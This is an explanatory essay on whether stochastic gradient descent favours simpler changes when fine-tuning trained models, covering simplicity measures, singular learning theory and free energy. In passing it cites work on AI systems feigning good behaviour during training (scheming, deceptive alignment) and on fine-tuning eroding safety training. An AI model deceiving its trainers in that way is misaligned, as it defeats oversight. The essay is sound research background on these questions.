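# Does stochastic gradient descent favour simpler changes to a trained model?

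## The conjecture and the ways to measure a simple change

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the standard method for training neural networks. A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. In a language model, the function takes a text and returns a probability for each possible next fragment of text. Training uses a loss, a number that is high when the network's outputs are far from the targets in the training data. SGD draws a small random batch of data, computes which change to the parameters θ lowers the loss L on that batch most steeply, and takes a small step in that direction, replacing θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where η sets the step size. It repeats this with fresh batches many thousands of times. Large models are mostly trained with close relatives of SGD, such as Adam, which rescale the steps. Here, "SGD" includes these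 methods unless the difference matters.

Language models are usually trained in stages. In pretraining, a model starts from random parameters and learns to predict a very large amount of text. Fine-tuning then continues the training on much less data, or on a reward for good answers, so that the model will, for example, follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests. Fine-tuning starts from the parameters of an already capable model, and the question is what kind of change it makes to them.

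LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a common form of fine-tuning that takes relatively few computing resources. Most of a network's parameters are in large tables of numbers called weight matrices. LoRA freezes each matrix W that it adapts and trains only an added term, BA, so that the new matrix is W + BA, where B has only r columns and A only r rows. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and r = 8, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. The trainable share of a whole model is typically less than 1%, according to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026).

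### Two claims that sound like one

Networks that start from random parameters tend to learn simple functions first and add complexity only as far as the data require. This tendency is called simplicity bias, and *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022) traces it through several earlier theories. In an extreme case from *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), networks that could have classified images by either of two features used only the simpler one. Simplicity bias concerns the whole function that the trained network computes.

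The conjecture about trained models is that when SGD starts from a trained model and has to fit new data, training ends at simpler changes to the model more often than at complicated ones that would have fitted the data just as well.

The second claim does not follow from the first. Suppose we fine-tune a language model of several gigabytes on a hundred cooking questions and reward any correct answer in French. The simplest function that earns full reward is probably a list of a hundred stored answers, which would take up some tens of kilobytes and be far simpler than any language model. But to reach it, SGD would have to remove nearly everything the model can do, and removing it would not increase the reward. The simplest change is to make the model answer in French and leave the rest of it as it was. The resulting model is slightly more complex than the original, since it keeps everything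 and adds a language switch.

Part of the usual explanation for simplicity bias also does not apply to changes to a trained model. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), a long study of whether AI systems might feign good behaviour in training, cites evidence that randomly chosen starting parameters are more likely to produce simpler functions, even before any optimisation. A trained model's parameters are not chosen at random, so to the extent that the bias comes from the random start, there is no reason to expect it when training continues from a trained model.

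A preference for simple changes can even lead SGD away from simple functions. *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape*, a write-up from a 2023 research programme, describes SGD as a greedy search. Once a network has a solution that works reasonably well, refining it is easier than overhauling it, even if the overhaul would lead to a simpler solution. The write-up argues that guessing twenty parameters correctly at once is exponentially harder than guessing ten, keeping the improvement, and then guessing another ten. On this account, each change is small and easy, but together they form a patchwork of partial solutions.

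To test the conjecture, an experimenter needs a case in which at least two different changes would fit the new data about equally well, and a way to tell which one training reached. The experimenter also has to fix a measure of simplicity beforehand, which is not easy.

### Five measures of a change

"Simple" has no settled meaning for networks. Under Evan Hubinger's 2019 post *Inductive biases stick around*, a commenter complained that people who call a network simple usually mean either that its function is smooth or that it has a short description, and that a network can have one property without the other. A tall square wave, for example, has a short description but is not smooth. Penalising large weights makes a network smoother without shortening its description, while rounding the weights shortens the description without making the network smoother. "Simple" is just as ambiguous when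 applied to changes, and there are at least five candidate measures of a change's simplicity.

The most obvious measure is the distance moved in parameter space, ‖θ − θ₀‖, where θ₀ is the starting model. By this measure, the conjecture is true for a linear model with squared loss, where gradient descent reaches the shortest change that fits the new examples. *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, by Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, uses this fact. It holds because each step is a weighted sum of the gradients at the training examples, so the total change stays in the space those gradients span. Any other change that fits equals this one plus a component at right angles to that space, and is therefore longer.

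The distance the parameters move doesn't measure how the change affects the model's outputs. Swapping two hidden neurons along with all their connections moves the parameters a long way but leaves the function exactly the same. Awasthi and colleagues prove that a small movement can still alter a model's outputs on inputs unrelated to the fine-tuning data, whenever the parameter directions that matter for the new examples also matter for those inputs.

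Rank counts the independent directions in the difference between the new and the old weight matrix. LoRA caps it at r. Rank doesn't measure the size or content of a change. A rank-one change to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix still has over eight thousand free numbers. A trace of noise in every entry is also enough to make the exact rank maximal. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared several ways of fine-tuning without a LoRA-style cap and found full-rank changes in all of them. That counts against a strict low-rank version of the conjecture, but leaves open whether a few directions accounted for most of each change. A LoRA run cannot show that SGD prefers low-rank changes, because the set-up allows no others.

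Description length is the number of bits needed to specify the change, given the original model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues make a version of this precise. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, they define

C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that, with access to θ, scores at least δ on T.

No algorithm can compute this quantity in general. We can only bound it from above, by finding a working program. Changing the programming language changes the quantity by at most an additive constant. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count the bits in a Python script, including any data or weights it contains, but not those in the standard libraries.

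Description length doesn't measure how easily SGD could find the change. A short description also isn't enough to show that SGD favoured a simpler change over a more complicated one, because every fine-tune on a small dataset has a short description. A script containing the fine-tuning data and the training loop reproduces the change if run with the same random seed, and that script is not much longer than the dataset, however complicated the resulting weights look.

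KL divergence measures change in a model's outputs rather than its weights. For two distributions p and q over answers, it is the sum of p·log(p/q), which is zero only if they are identical. Shenfeld and colleagues average the divergence of the fine-tuned model from the original over questions from the new task, and use it to predict how much the model forgets of its older skills. In a small image-classification task, a curve fitted to this average accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, against 34% to 58% for three measures of weight change. In language models, the figure for KL was 71%. So, at least for forgetting, KL captures something that the size of the weight change doesn't. It doesn't measure how the network computes its answers or, importantly, how its outputs change on questions outside the average.

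The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how fast the volume of nearby low-loss parameters shrinks as the allowed loss falls. A lower LLC means a simpler solution. The measure does not account for the path training took to reach that solution.

### French always, or French for cooking

An invented example shows how far these measures can disagree about which change is simpler. A model learned French in pretraining but answers English questions in English. It is then fine-tuned on English cooking questions with French answers. The model could fit these data equally well by answering everything in French or by answering in French only when the question is about cooking.

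"Answer in French" is shorter in words than the conditional version, which needs the same instruction plus a clause about cooking. The clause adds to the length of the description, though perhaps only by a few bits if the model already has an internal signal for cooking.

KL divergence reverses the ranking when it is averaged over everyday questions. Suppose 2% of those questions are about cooking, and switching an answer to French produces a divergence of D. The model that always answers in French has an average divergence of D, while the model that uses French only for cooking questions has 0.02D, fifty times less. If we average over cooking questions alone, as we would when measuring on the new task, both models have a divergence of D.

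A toy calculation shows how distance and rank apply to the two changes. Suppose that each question reaches some layer of the network as a pair of numbers, x. The first number is 2 for every question and represents what all questions have in common. The second is 1 for cooking questions and 0 for the rest. Fine-tuning adds a push towards French equal to w·x, where w starts at zero, and the push must equal 1 on cooking questions to fit the data. The always-French change uses only the common part, with w = (0.5, 0), a distance of 0.5 from the start. The cooking-only change uses only the cooking part, with w = (0, 1), a distance of 1. Both changes have rank one, since each multiplies a single trigger by a single direction in the output. Distance favours always-French here, but it would favour cooking-only if the sizes of the two parts were swapped.

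| Measure | Always French | French for cooking only | Simpler change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.5 | 1 | Always French |
| Rank | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| Description length | One instruction | The instruction plus a condition | Always French |
| KL, everyday questions | D | 0.02D | Cooking only |
| KL, cooking questions | D | D | Tie |
| LLC | Needs measurement | Needs measurement | Unknown |

These scores are illustrative and don't come from an experiment. They show why the claim that SGD prefers the simplest change predicts nothing unless it specifies a measure of simplicity. Whichever change the model made, it would count as the simplest under one of the measures.

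Gradient descent in the toy model ends up between the two options. It reaches the shortest w that fits, (0.4, 0.2), which has a length of about 0.45 and pushes cooking questions towards French by 1 and all other questions by 0.8. If the sizes of the two parts are swapped, the push on other questions drops to 0.2. Real networks are not linear and may behave differently, but the calculation is a reason not to expect training to produce exactly one of two behaviours we can name.

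### Who has stated the conjecture

No single source appears to have first stated the conjecture in the form given above, but it has partial precursors, several of them in online discussions about AI safety. Hubinger's post *Inductive biases stick around* takes SGD's biases to be roughly a preference for simplicity, and argues that among models that fit the same data perfectly, larger ones can be simpler than smaller ones. This claim is about whole models rather than changes to them. *Pre-Training + Fine-Tuning Favors Deception* comes closer to discussing changes, because its argument depends on what is easy to alter in a model that pretraining has already made capable. *Distillation of how likely is deceptive alignment* correctly treats a short path for gradient descent and the simplicity of the final model as separate considerations.

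The best-developed related idea is the hypothesis that gradient descent favours general circuits (a circuit is a part of a network that carries out one identifiable computation). Pope (2022), in *Hypothesis*, gives a mechanism. Suppose a network has to memorise two input-output pairs. It can store each pair in its own component or both in a shared one. A training step on the first pair strengthens only the component that stores it, and the other component may even decay, because networks lose skills that the current training data do not use. Every step strengthens a shared component, so it should eventually become dominant. "General" here means only that a circuit gives right answers on many training examples, and both arrangements in this example would fail on new inputs.

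Pope thought generality and simplicity were closely related, because a general circuit is, other things equal, more likely to be simple. He said that he had not confirmed the hypothesis experimentally and was unsure how to isolate the mechanism. Rohin Shah, whose rival account of late generalisation Pope was disputing, replied that if the memorising circuits already gave nearly full probability to every right answer, the gradients would vanish and the network would stop changing. That objection matters especially for trained models, because reinforcement can favour one circuit over another only while some loss remains. Shah accepted that shallow circuits probably merge into more general ones in most networks. More recently, *Shared Gradient Discovery and Superposition*, by Mircea, Sadrtdinov and colleagues, proposed a similar mechanism for language models, in which gradients shared between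 examples lead to solutions that generalise.

Pope's mechanism is about circuits that compete during training, and it does not necessarily settle what happens in fine-tuning. It does not predict which circuit wins in the French example. All the training questions are about cooking, so the always-French circuit and the cooking-only circuit are right equally often and gain equally from every step. Carlsmith offers a different reason to expect simplicity, which he finds the most compelling. He argues that an algorithm that uses fewer parameters leaves more of them free for other work that earns reward. That pressure is probably weak in a brief fine-tune of a model with spare capacity.

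The closest published statement about trained models comes from Shenfeld and colleagues, who propose that among all ways to solve a new task, reinforcement learning (RL) favours those closest in KL to the original model. The principle applies to on-policy methods, in which the model writes its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The argument rests on a lemma. If the wrong answers are removed from a model's distribution and the remaining probabilities are rescaled to sum to one, the result is closer in KL to the original than any other distribution that never gives a wrong answer. On-policy training repeatedly makes updates of this kind, and under fairly strong assumptions (a finite set of answers, a right-or-wrong reward, a convex family of models) it converges to the closest solution in the family. Supervised fine-tuning, where the answers come from outside the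 model, can end up arbitrarily far from the original.

This difference comes from the source of the answers rather than from SGD, since both kinds of training follow gradients. For the small image task, Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which correct labels lay closest to the original model, and supervised training on those labels preserved older skills better than reinforcement learning did. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning can also end far from the original model without refuting the conjecture, because fixed labels determine the outputs on the training questions. Only the weights and the model's behaviour on other questions can still vary.

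### Three questions to keep apart

A simple change is enough if at least one exists that adapts the model to the new task. A successful LoRA run or a short program that adapts the model shows that one exists, but neither is evidence of what unrestricted training would do. The answer also depends on the starting model. *Leveraging free energy in pretraining model selection for improved fine-tuning* (2024) scores a pretrained model by how densely parameters that suit a new task lie around it.

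To test whether SGD favours a simple change, the experimenter has to leave training free to make a more complicated one, and has to know that a more complicated one would have fitted equally well. Evidence of this kind is much scarcer than evidence for the first question, which people often offer in its place.

Poppi and Lukas (2026), in *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion*, start from the observation that fine-tuning on harmless data can partly undo behaviours a model learned earlier, including those from safety training. Simplicity could make a change more or less likely to last. On Pope's account, a circuit used on many kinds of data should recover from damage that would destroy a narrow one. But a change that was easy to make may also be easy to reverse. The research agenda in *Learning Theory*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lists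 how quickly models forget safety constraints under continual fine-tuning, and whether theory can give an upper bound on the rate, among the questions on which the institute knows of no prior work.

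## The free-energy account

Singular learning theory offers the best-developed candidate explanation for why training would end at a simpler change when a more complicated one fits the data equally well. This branch of Bayesian statistics, developed by Sumio Watanabe and his students, covers models in which different parameter settings can compute the same function, including neural networks. Its central formula describes exactly how simplicity affects Bayesian inference, but nobody has proved that SGD behaves the same way.

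### From the posterior to the formula

Bayesian inference doesn't end at one set of parameters. It begins with a prior φ(θ), a probability density over all parameter settings, and shifts probability towards the settings that predict the data well. Let Lₙ(θ) be the average loss over n examples, where the loss on an example is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. The unit of this loss is the nat. The probability of all n answers together is then exp(−nLₙ(θ)), and by Bayes' rule the new density, called the posterior, is proportional to

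φ(θ) · exp(−nLₙ(θ)).

Any single setting has a negligible share of the posterior, so we have to compare regions of parameter space. The weight of a region A is the total over all the settings in it, and its free energy is minus the logarithm of that weight:

Z(A) = ∫ φ(θ) · exp(−nLₙ(θ)) dθ, taken over A, and F(A) = −log Z(A).

A region whose free energy is 3 nats lower than another's has about twenty times the posterior probability. *A short ‘derivation’ of Watanabe’s Free Energy Formula* compares regions to the macrostates of physics, which are more likely when more microscopic arrangements produce them. Similarly, a region can have a high posterior probability because it contains a few excellent parameter settings or a great many fairly good ones.

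To separate these two contributions, let θ* be the best setting in the region. A setting whose average loss is higher by ε has its weight multiplied by exp(−nε). That factor is close to 1 while ε is well below 1/n and close to 0 once ε is well above it. So the weight of the region is roughly the weight factor at its best setting times the volume of settings whose loss is within 1/n of the best:

Z(A) ≈ exp(−nLₙ(θ*)) · V(1/n).

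For small ε, the volume V(ε) shrinks roughly as a power of ε, that is, as c·ε^λ. The exponent λ is the LLC, which *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) made explicit as a measure for neural networks. Putting in ε = 1/n and taking minus the logarithm gives Watanabe's formula:

F(A) ≈ n·Lₙ(θ*) + λ·log n + smaller terms.

The smaller terms include one that grows only as log log n, and others that stay bounded and depend on the prior and the extent of the region.

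If two regions have equal loss, the one with the lower LLC has more weight, by a factor that grows as n to the power of the difference in LLC. With a difference of 0.5 and 10,000 examples, the factor is 100. *Patterning* (2026) calls this principle internal model selection, and it is the free-energy account's main support for the conjecture. If the losses differ, the region with lower loss always has more weight once n is large enough, because the loss term grows with n and the LLC term only with log n. With fewer examples, a simpler region with higher loss can have more weight. *DSLT 2. Why Neural Networks obey Occam’s Razor* shows this for a model with one parameter and two minima, where most of the posterior sits at the flatter minimum, which has slightly higher loss, until there are enough data.

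### What the LLC counts

Two loss functions, each with parameters x and y, show what the exponent measures. Both have their minimum, zero, at the origin. The parameters run from −1 to 1, so the parameter space has an area of 4.

Suppose the loss is x² + y². The settings with a loss of at most ε form a disc of radius √ε and area πε. The area is proportional to ε¹, so the LLC is 1.

Now suppose the loss is x²y². It is zero along both axes, and the settings with a loss of at most ε form a cross with area √ε·(4 + 2·log(1/ε)). The leading power of ε is ½, so the LLC is ½.

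| Allowed loss | Area for x² + y² | Area for x²y² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.031 | 1.32 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00031 | 0.22 |

When the allowed loss falls by a factor of 100, the area of the disc shrinks by the same factor, while the area of the cross shrinks by a factor of about 6. The logarithm in the area of the cross comes from the point where its arms meet. This logarithm corresponds to a second number, the multiplicity m, which is 2 for the cross and 1 for the disc. The multiplicity contributes −(m−1)·log log n to the free energy. A loss of x² alone, which has one straight valley, has the same LLC as the cross but a multiplicity of 1.

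In the AXRP podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet, one of the mathematicians who brought the theory to deep learning, interprets such examples as constraints. x² + y² is zero only if both x and y are zero, while x²y² is zero if either is, which is easier to satisfy. If the loss near a minimum looks like a sum of squares, the LLC is half the number of squares. If that sum includes only eight of a model's ten parameters, the LLC is 4, because the other two can vary without changing the loss. But counting parameters doesn't work in general. With a loss of x⁴, for example, the one parameter adds only ¼, because x⁴ rises more slowly than x² near zero.

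### Estimating it in a real network

Nobody can measure these volumes directly in a network with millions of parameters. Instead, researchers start at a trained setting θ* and let a sampler wander around it. The usual sampler takes steps like those of SGD with extra random noise, and aims to visit each setting in proportion to

exp(−nβLₙ(θ) − (γ/2)·‖θ − θ*‖²).

Here β sets how strongly the sampler avoids high loss, and γ sets how strongly it is kept near θ*. The estimate is nβ times the difference between the average loss of the settings the sampler visits and the loss at θ*. If many directions are flat, the sampler can move around without raising the loss much, so the estimate is low. For the loss x² + y², with β = 1 and γ = 0, an ideal sampler has an average loss of 1/n, so the estimate is 1, which is the correct value.

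According to *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025), γ should let the sampler cover the minimum without reaching neighbouring minima. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023), Chen, Lau and colleagues obtained negative estimates at very flat points, although the true value can't be negative.

In deep linear networks, where the exact values are known, the estimates were fairly accurate at up to a hundred million parameters. For language models, no known values exist for comparison. In the AXRP interview, Murfet trusted changes in the estimate during training more than its absolute size. That is a problem for the persistence argument, which needs the difference in value between two separate regions. Theory doesn't yet provide the missing exact values. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*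 (2026) gives only bounds for three-layer networks, and for some of these networks an earlier formula is far from the known values.

### Is a low LLC a short description?

Murfet has warned against reading λ as a description length, although both fall when a model needs fewer parameters. In his example, a machine reads a computer program from a tape, with some small chance of misreading each symbol. These chances of error are the parameters. A symbol that the program needs adds at most ½ to the LLC. If the program still gives the right output after up to s misreadings of that symbol, the symbol adds at most 1/(s + 2). Two programs of the same length that give the same outputs can therefore have different LLCs, and the posterior favours the one that tolerates errors. If networks work in a similar way, a behaviour with built-in backups could have a lower LLC than one would expect from its description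 length.

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau, Murfet and colleagues, 2025) has since established a more careful link. It considers a message in two parts: a model, written to limited precision, and then the data, encoded with the model's help. The paper proves that some such code exceeds the ideal length by only λ·log n plus smaller terms, provided that the model class contains the true distribution. The code gives short descriptions to functions that fill a large volume of the network's parameter space. Vergara-Browne and colleagues instead measured the simplicity of a change by the length of a Python script.

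Urdshals and colleagues also tested the link on Pythia, a family of open language models, using models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They rounded the weights to fewer and fewer distinct values until the loss rose by 0.5. Over a large part of training, the number of values a model needed rose almost linearly with its estimated LLC (R² = 0.98). This is good evidence that the estimates are related to compressibility, though the linear fits exclude some checkpoints and the estimates are sensitive to the sampler's settings.

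When we compute λ on fine-tuning data, it measures how precisely those data determine the parameters near the new solution, whatever the old parameters were. It therefore doesn't measure how much the model has changed, and a large change can have a lower λ than a small one.

### When would a behaviour survive new data?

Using the formula to predict persistence is an inference, not a theorem or an experimental result. Suppose that a trained model has some behaviour, and divide the parameter settings into a region that keeps it and a region that loses it. Let n now count only the new examples. The difference in free energy is

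F(keep) − F(lose) ≈ n·ΔL + Δλ·log n + Δc,

where ΔL is the extra loss per new example from keeping the behaviour, Δλ is the difference in LLC on the new data, and Δc collects the smaller terms. A negative result means that most of the posterior keeps the behaviour.

Suppose that keeping the behaviour raises the loss on the new data by 0.001 nats per example, but that the region which keeps it has an LLC lower by 5. If we ignore Δc, the two regions have equal weight when n/log n = 5/0.001 = 5,000, which gives n ≈ 54,500.

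| New examples | Cost of the higher loss (nats) | Saving from the lower LLC (nats) | Region with more weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 34.5 | Keep, by 33.5 |
| 5,000 | 5 | 42.6 | Keep, by 37.6 |
| 50,000 | 50 | 54.1 | Keep, by 4.1 |
| 60,000 | 60 | 55.0 | Lose, by 5.0 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 57.6 | Lose, by 42.4 |

Each further example counts 0.001 nats against keeping the behaviour and about 5/n nats in favour of it. The second amount shrinks as n grows, so the advantage of keeping the behaviour is greatest at 5,000 examples and declines from there. The switch is sharp, with odds of about 60 to 1 for keeping the behaviour at 50,000 examples and almost 150 to 1 against it at 60,000. But the point at which it happens is less certain than the formula implies, because the formula neglects some terms. If those terms favoured losing the behaviour by 10 nats, the switch would come about 11,000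 examples earlier.

If the region that keeps the behaviour has both a higher loss and a higher LLC, only Δc can favour that region at any n. So when new data penalise a behaviour, simplicity can delay its disappearance but not prevent it.

When the behaviour lowers the loss on new data, the region that keeps it has more posterior weight once there are enough data. If keeping the behaviour is the more complex option, though, the region without it may have more weight at first. With the same numbers but the signs reversed, a behaviour that lowers the loss by 0.001 nats per example would be missing from most of the posterior until about 54,500 examples.

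Often the new data don't test the behaviour, so ΔL is zero. If the behaviour shares parameters with the new task, and keeping it changes how tightly the new data constrain them, the simpler option wins by a growing margin as examples accumulate. But if the behaviour has its own parameters, the new data leave those free, and free parameters add nothing to the LLC. For example, suppose that the loss on the new data is x² and that the model shows the behaviour whenever y is above 0.5. The regions with and without the behaviour both have an LLC of ½. With x and y between −1 and 1 and a flat prior, the behaviour has a quarter of the posterior weight however many examples arrive. Under gradient descent, however, y never moves because the loss has no slope in that direction, so a model that starts with the behaviour keeps it.

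This case matters most for the conjecture, because fine-tuning data usually test only a small part of what a model can do. A prior concentrated around the original model would give an answer closer to that of gradient descent, but the formula's leading terms don't include the prior. A KL penalty in post-training works somewhat like such a prior.

### Does SGD follow the posterior?

The loss x²y² shows that gradient descent and the Bayesian posterior can favour different points even without a barrier between them. Around the point x on the horizontal axis, the low-loss strip has a width proportional to 1/|x|. With 10,000 examples and a flat prior, the posterior is therefore about eight times as dense around x = 0.1 as around x = 0.8. Gradient descent with very small steps keeps x² − y² constant, so if it starts at (1, 0.6), it ends at (0.8, 0). It stays there instead of moving towards the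 origin, where the axes cross, because the gradient is zero. The end point depends on the starting point and the path of descent, neither of which appears in Watanabe's formula.

In the AXRP interview, Murfet said that the step from Bayesian learning to SGD has no rigorous justification so far. He thought the step was especially hard to justify for two solutions far apart in parameter space. Whether it holds approximately is an empirical question, and the most direct test used a very small network.

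Chen and colleagues studied the toy model of superposition, a network that receives six numbers, compresses them to two and tries to reconstruct the original six. In each example only one of the six is non-zero. The network has 18 parameters. Each input corresponds to an arrow in a plane, and the good solutions arrange the arrows as the corners of regular polygons. A pentagon represents five inputs and neglects the sixth, while a hexagon represents all six. For these shapes the exact values are known:

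| Solution | Loss | LLC |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 0.06874 | 7 |
| Variant of the pentagon | 0.06180 | 8.5 |
| Hexagon | 0.04819 | 8.5 |

The hexagon's LLC is 1.5 higher than the pentagon's because three more parameters have to take exact values. The formula predicts a switch from pentagon to hexagon at 601 examples if it allows for the prior, and near 445 if it uses only the loss and the LLC. When Chen and colleagues sampled from the actual posterior, using ten datasets at each size, the switch came between 600 and 700 examples. So the formula works well here when it allows for the prior, at least for Bayesian inference.

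They then trained the network with SGD on 1,000 examples, starting near a four-cornered solution to make transitions easier to see. In a further 400 runs, they started from posterior samples drawn at a small n. The loss curves had plateaus at the same kinds of polygon that dominate the posterior, and when the loss dropped from one plateau to the next, the estimated LLC rose. SGD thus moved from simple, inaccurate solutions to complex, accurate ones, as the posterior does when n grows.

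But Chen and colleagues never saw SGD go from the pentagon to the hexagon. At 1,000 examples, the formula with these values gives the hexagon about 1,700 times the weight of the pentagon. SGD did move from the pentagon to its variant, which has the same LLC as the hexagon but a higher loss. Chen and colleagues suggest that distance or a barrier of high loss can block a transition, or that this one may just be very unlikely at any given step. Their Bayesian antecedent hypothesis is that the transitions SGD makes have Bayesian counterparts. Under this hypothesis, a Bayesian transition may or may not have a counterpart in SGD. Of the eight SGD transitions they list, six probably have a Bayesian counterpart, and the analysis of the other two was inconclusive.

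This modestly supports the conjecture. In these runs, simple solutions were learned before complex ones. The runs don't show a preference among equally accurate solutions, and none began from a model trained on other data. The experiment discussed below, on transformers that learn ridge regression and later drop it, tests for the same trade-off in a larger network.

### A version built around the starting model

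*A Bayesian Model Selection Criterion for Selecting Pretraining Checkpoints* (Munn and Wei, 2025) accounts for the starting point with a downstream free energy. This is minus the logarithm of the same kind of weight, computed with the loss on the new task and only over a small ball around the pretrained parameters. For m new examples, it is approximately m times the lowest new-task loss in the ball, plus the LLC on the new task times log m. A pretrained model whose nearby settings have somewhat higher new-task loss can still have a lower free energy, which is better, if those settings fill a larger volume.

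The new task is often unknown during pretraining, so Munn and Wei looked for a measure that needs only the pretraining data. They prove that a similar quantity computed on that data is an upper bound on the downstream free energy, if the two data distributions are related in a suitable way. They tested this by pretraining networks with different learning rates, batch sizes and momentum (which carries part of each step over into the next). Larger learning rates, smaller batches and higher momentum are known to lower the free energy. They then gave each network a fresh output layer, fine-tuned it on a new task with a much smaller learning rate for the older layers, and averaged the results over five random seeds. Networks with lower pretraining free energy reached higher accuracy on the new task, and the correlation was stronger than for the other pretraining measures they tried.

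These results compare different starting models rather than different changes to the same model, so they don't show which of two available changes SGD would make. The training settings may also have helped for reasons other than free energy.

### The other free energy

"Free energy" has a second meaning in work on SGD, closer to its use in physics. Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues (2025), in *SGD as Free Energy Minimization*, look at the whole spread of weights that SGD visits when it runs for a long time at a fixed learning rate. They propose that this spread minimises

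F = U − TS,

where U is the average training loss, S is the entropy of the spread (roughly, the logarithm of the volume it covers), and T is a temperature that rises with the learning rate.

They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, for 1.6 million steps at each of many learning rates. One network was too small to fit all the training images and the other was large enough. They estimated the entropy from the distances between 1,000 successive weight settings. For each learning rate, they chose the temperature T at which the observed spread of weights had the lowest free energy among the spreads seen at all the learning rates. This choice guarantees a fit wherever such a T exists, so the test was whether one exists over a wide range of learning rates and rises steadily with the learning rate. It did in the small network, and in the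 large one at moderate learning rates. At low learning rates, the large network's temperature decayed towards zero and SGD simply minimised the loss.

The difference comes from gradient noise. If a network can fit every example perfectly, the gradient on each example is zero at the optimum, so random batches no longer move the weights. A network that can't fit them all always has some gradient noise. Sadrtdinov and colleagues point out that fine-tuning a large model on a small dataset is the first kind of case. This weakens the free-energy account in the case where the conjecture needs it. At zero temperature the entropy term disappears, leaving only the training loss, which can't distinguish between two changes that fit equally well. Any preference between them would have to come from the starting point, the path, or noise earlier in the run.

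The two free energies are related but not interchangeable. Watanabe's is defined for each region of parameter space, with a penalty that depends on the number of examples, n, while the other is defined for a whole distribution of weights, with a penalty that depends on the learning rate. Among all distributions, the one that minimises U − TS has a density proportional to exp(−L/T), which is the Bayesian posterior when T = 1/n and the prior is flat. If SGD reached that minimum at that temperature, its weights would follow the Bayesian posterior. The experiments don't establish this, because they compare the distribution at each learning rate only with those at other learning rates, not with every possible distribution.

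### Examples are not steps

Watanabe's formula also leaves out training time, because its n is the number of examples, not the number of SGD steps. Ten passes over 6,000 new examples give SGD 60,000 chances to move away from a behaviour that raises the loss by 0.001 nats. But n is still 6,000, and in the worked example the posterior favours the region that keeps the behaviour by more than 37 nats. Conversely, one pass over 100,000 examples at a tiny learning rate may barely move the weights, although the posterior would have switched to the region without the behaviour well before n reached 100,000.

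Fine-tuning also usually drops the pretraining data, whereas a Bayesian would count the old examples along with the new ones. In the worked example, a behaviour that lowered the loss on a million pretraining examples by 0.0001 nats each would start with an advantage of 100 nats. This would move the switch from about 54,500 new examples to about 160,000. When SGD runs without the pretraining data, that data affects the result only through the starting weights.

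## Random networks compared with trained ones

The free-energy account holds only if SGD favours large-volume regions of parameter space. One way to check this is to compare trained networks with networks whose parameters are drawn at random. If both kinds compute much the same functions, simplicity bias comes mainly from the network's architecture rather than from SGD. If they differ, SGD adds a bias of its own.

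### Why a random network is often simple

An architecture maps each parameter setting to one function. Many settings can map to the same function, and some functions have vastly more settings than others.

Suppose a network has one hidden layer, every weight is −1, 0 or 1, and each hidden neuron has ten incoming weights and one outgoing weight. If a function needs a certain neuron, all eleven of its weights may have to take exact values, so only one setting works. If the function doesn't need the neuron, an outgoing weight of 0 switches it off, and the other ten weights can take any of 3¹⁰ = 59,049 settings. Each neuron that a function doesn't need therefore makes randomly drawn weights about 59,000 times as likely to produce that function.

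A random draw of continuous weights never hits exact values, so the argument only works for functions that a network still computes when every weight is slightly off. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) extends it to deep networks with continuous weights. The learner in the paper picks at random among all the weight settings that fit n training examples, without favouring simpler ones. If a small network of width w and depth d can compute the true function, a random network of width W and depth D that fits the data is wrong on a new input with a probability of at most about w·d·W·D/n, ignoring constants and logarithms. For w = 10, d = 3, W = 1,000 and D = 10, the numerator is 300,000, while the large network has about 9 million parameters.

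Each complex function is improbable, but there are far more complex functions than simple ones, so a random draw could still usually be complex. Experiments are needed to determine whether the bias towards simple functions is strong enough to outweigh the number of complex ones.

### Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues compared how likely SGD is to produce each function with how likely random sampling is to produce it. In their main experiment, they trained networks with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons to tell whether handwritten digits were even or odd, using 10,000 images from the MNIST dataset. They identified each function by the labels it gave to 100 test images, which allows 2¹⁰⁰ (about 1.3 × 10³⁰) functions. They trained networks from a million random starting points, stopped each run once the network classified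 every training image correctly, and counted how often each function came up.

Drawing random parameters until a network fits 10,000 images would take far too long, so the researchers used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that describes random networks exactly if their layers are infinitely wide and approximately if their layers are wide but finite. They conditioned it on the same training data and drew a million functions from it.

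The two samples shared 913 functions, which made up 97.70% of the SGD sample and 99.96% of the random one. For the most common functions, the two probabilities typically differed by less than a factor of ten, even though the average function has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. The mean test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for random sampling. Only about 167,000 of the possible functions make three errors or fewer, so the bias towards them must be very large. The more probable functions were also simpler, meaning that fewer images lay close to a boundary between the two classes.

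The agreement held for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, for a recurrent network on film reviews and for several optimisers related to SGD, including Adam, though it was weaker in some cases. It became closer as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images.

These results are strong evidence that architecture accounts for much of simplicity bias, but the match across 913 functions is less detailed than it appears. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different test images were almost independent, so the probability of a whole function is roughly the product of the probabilities for single images. Much of the agreement may therefore arise because both methods tend to misclassify the same images.

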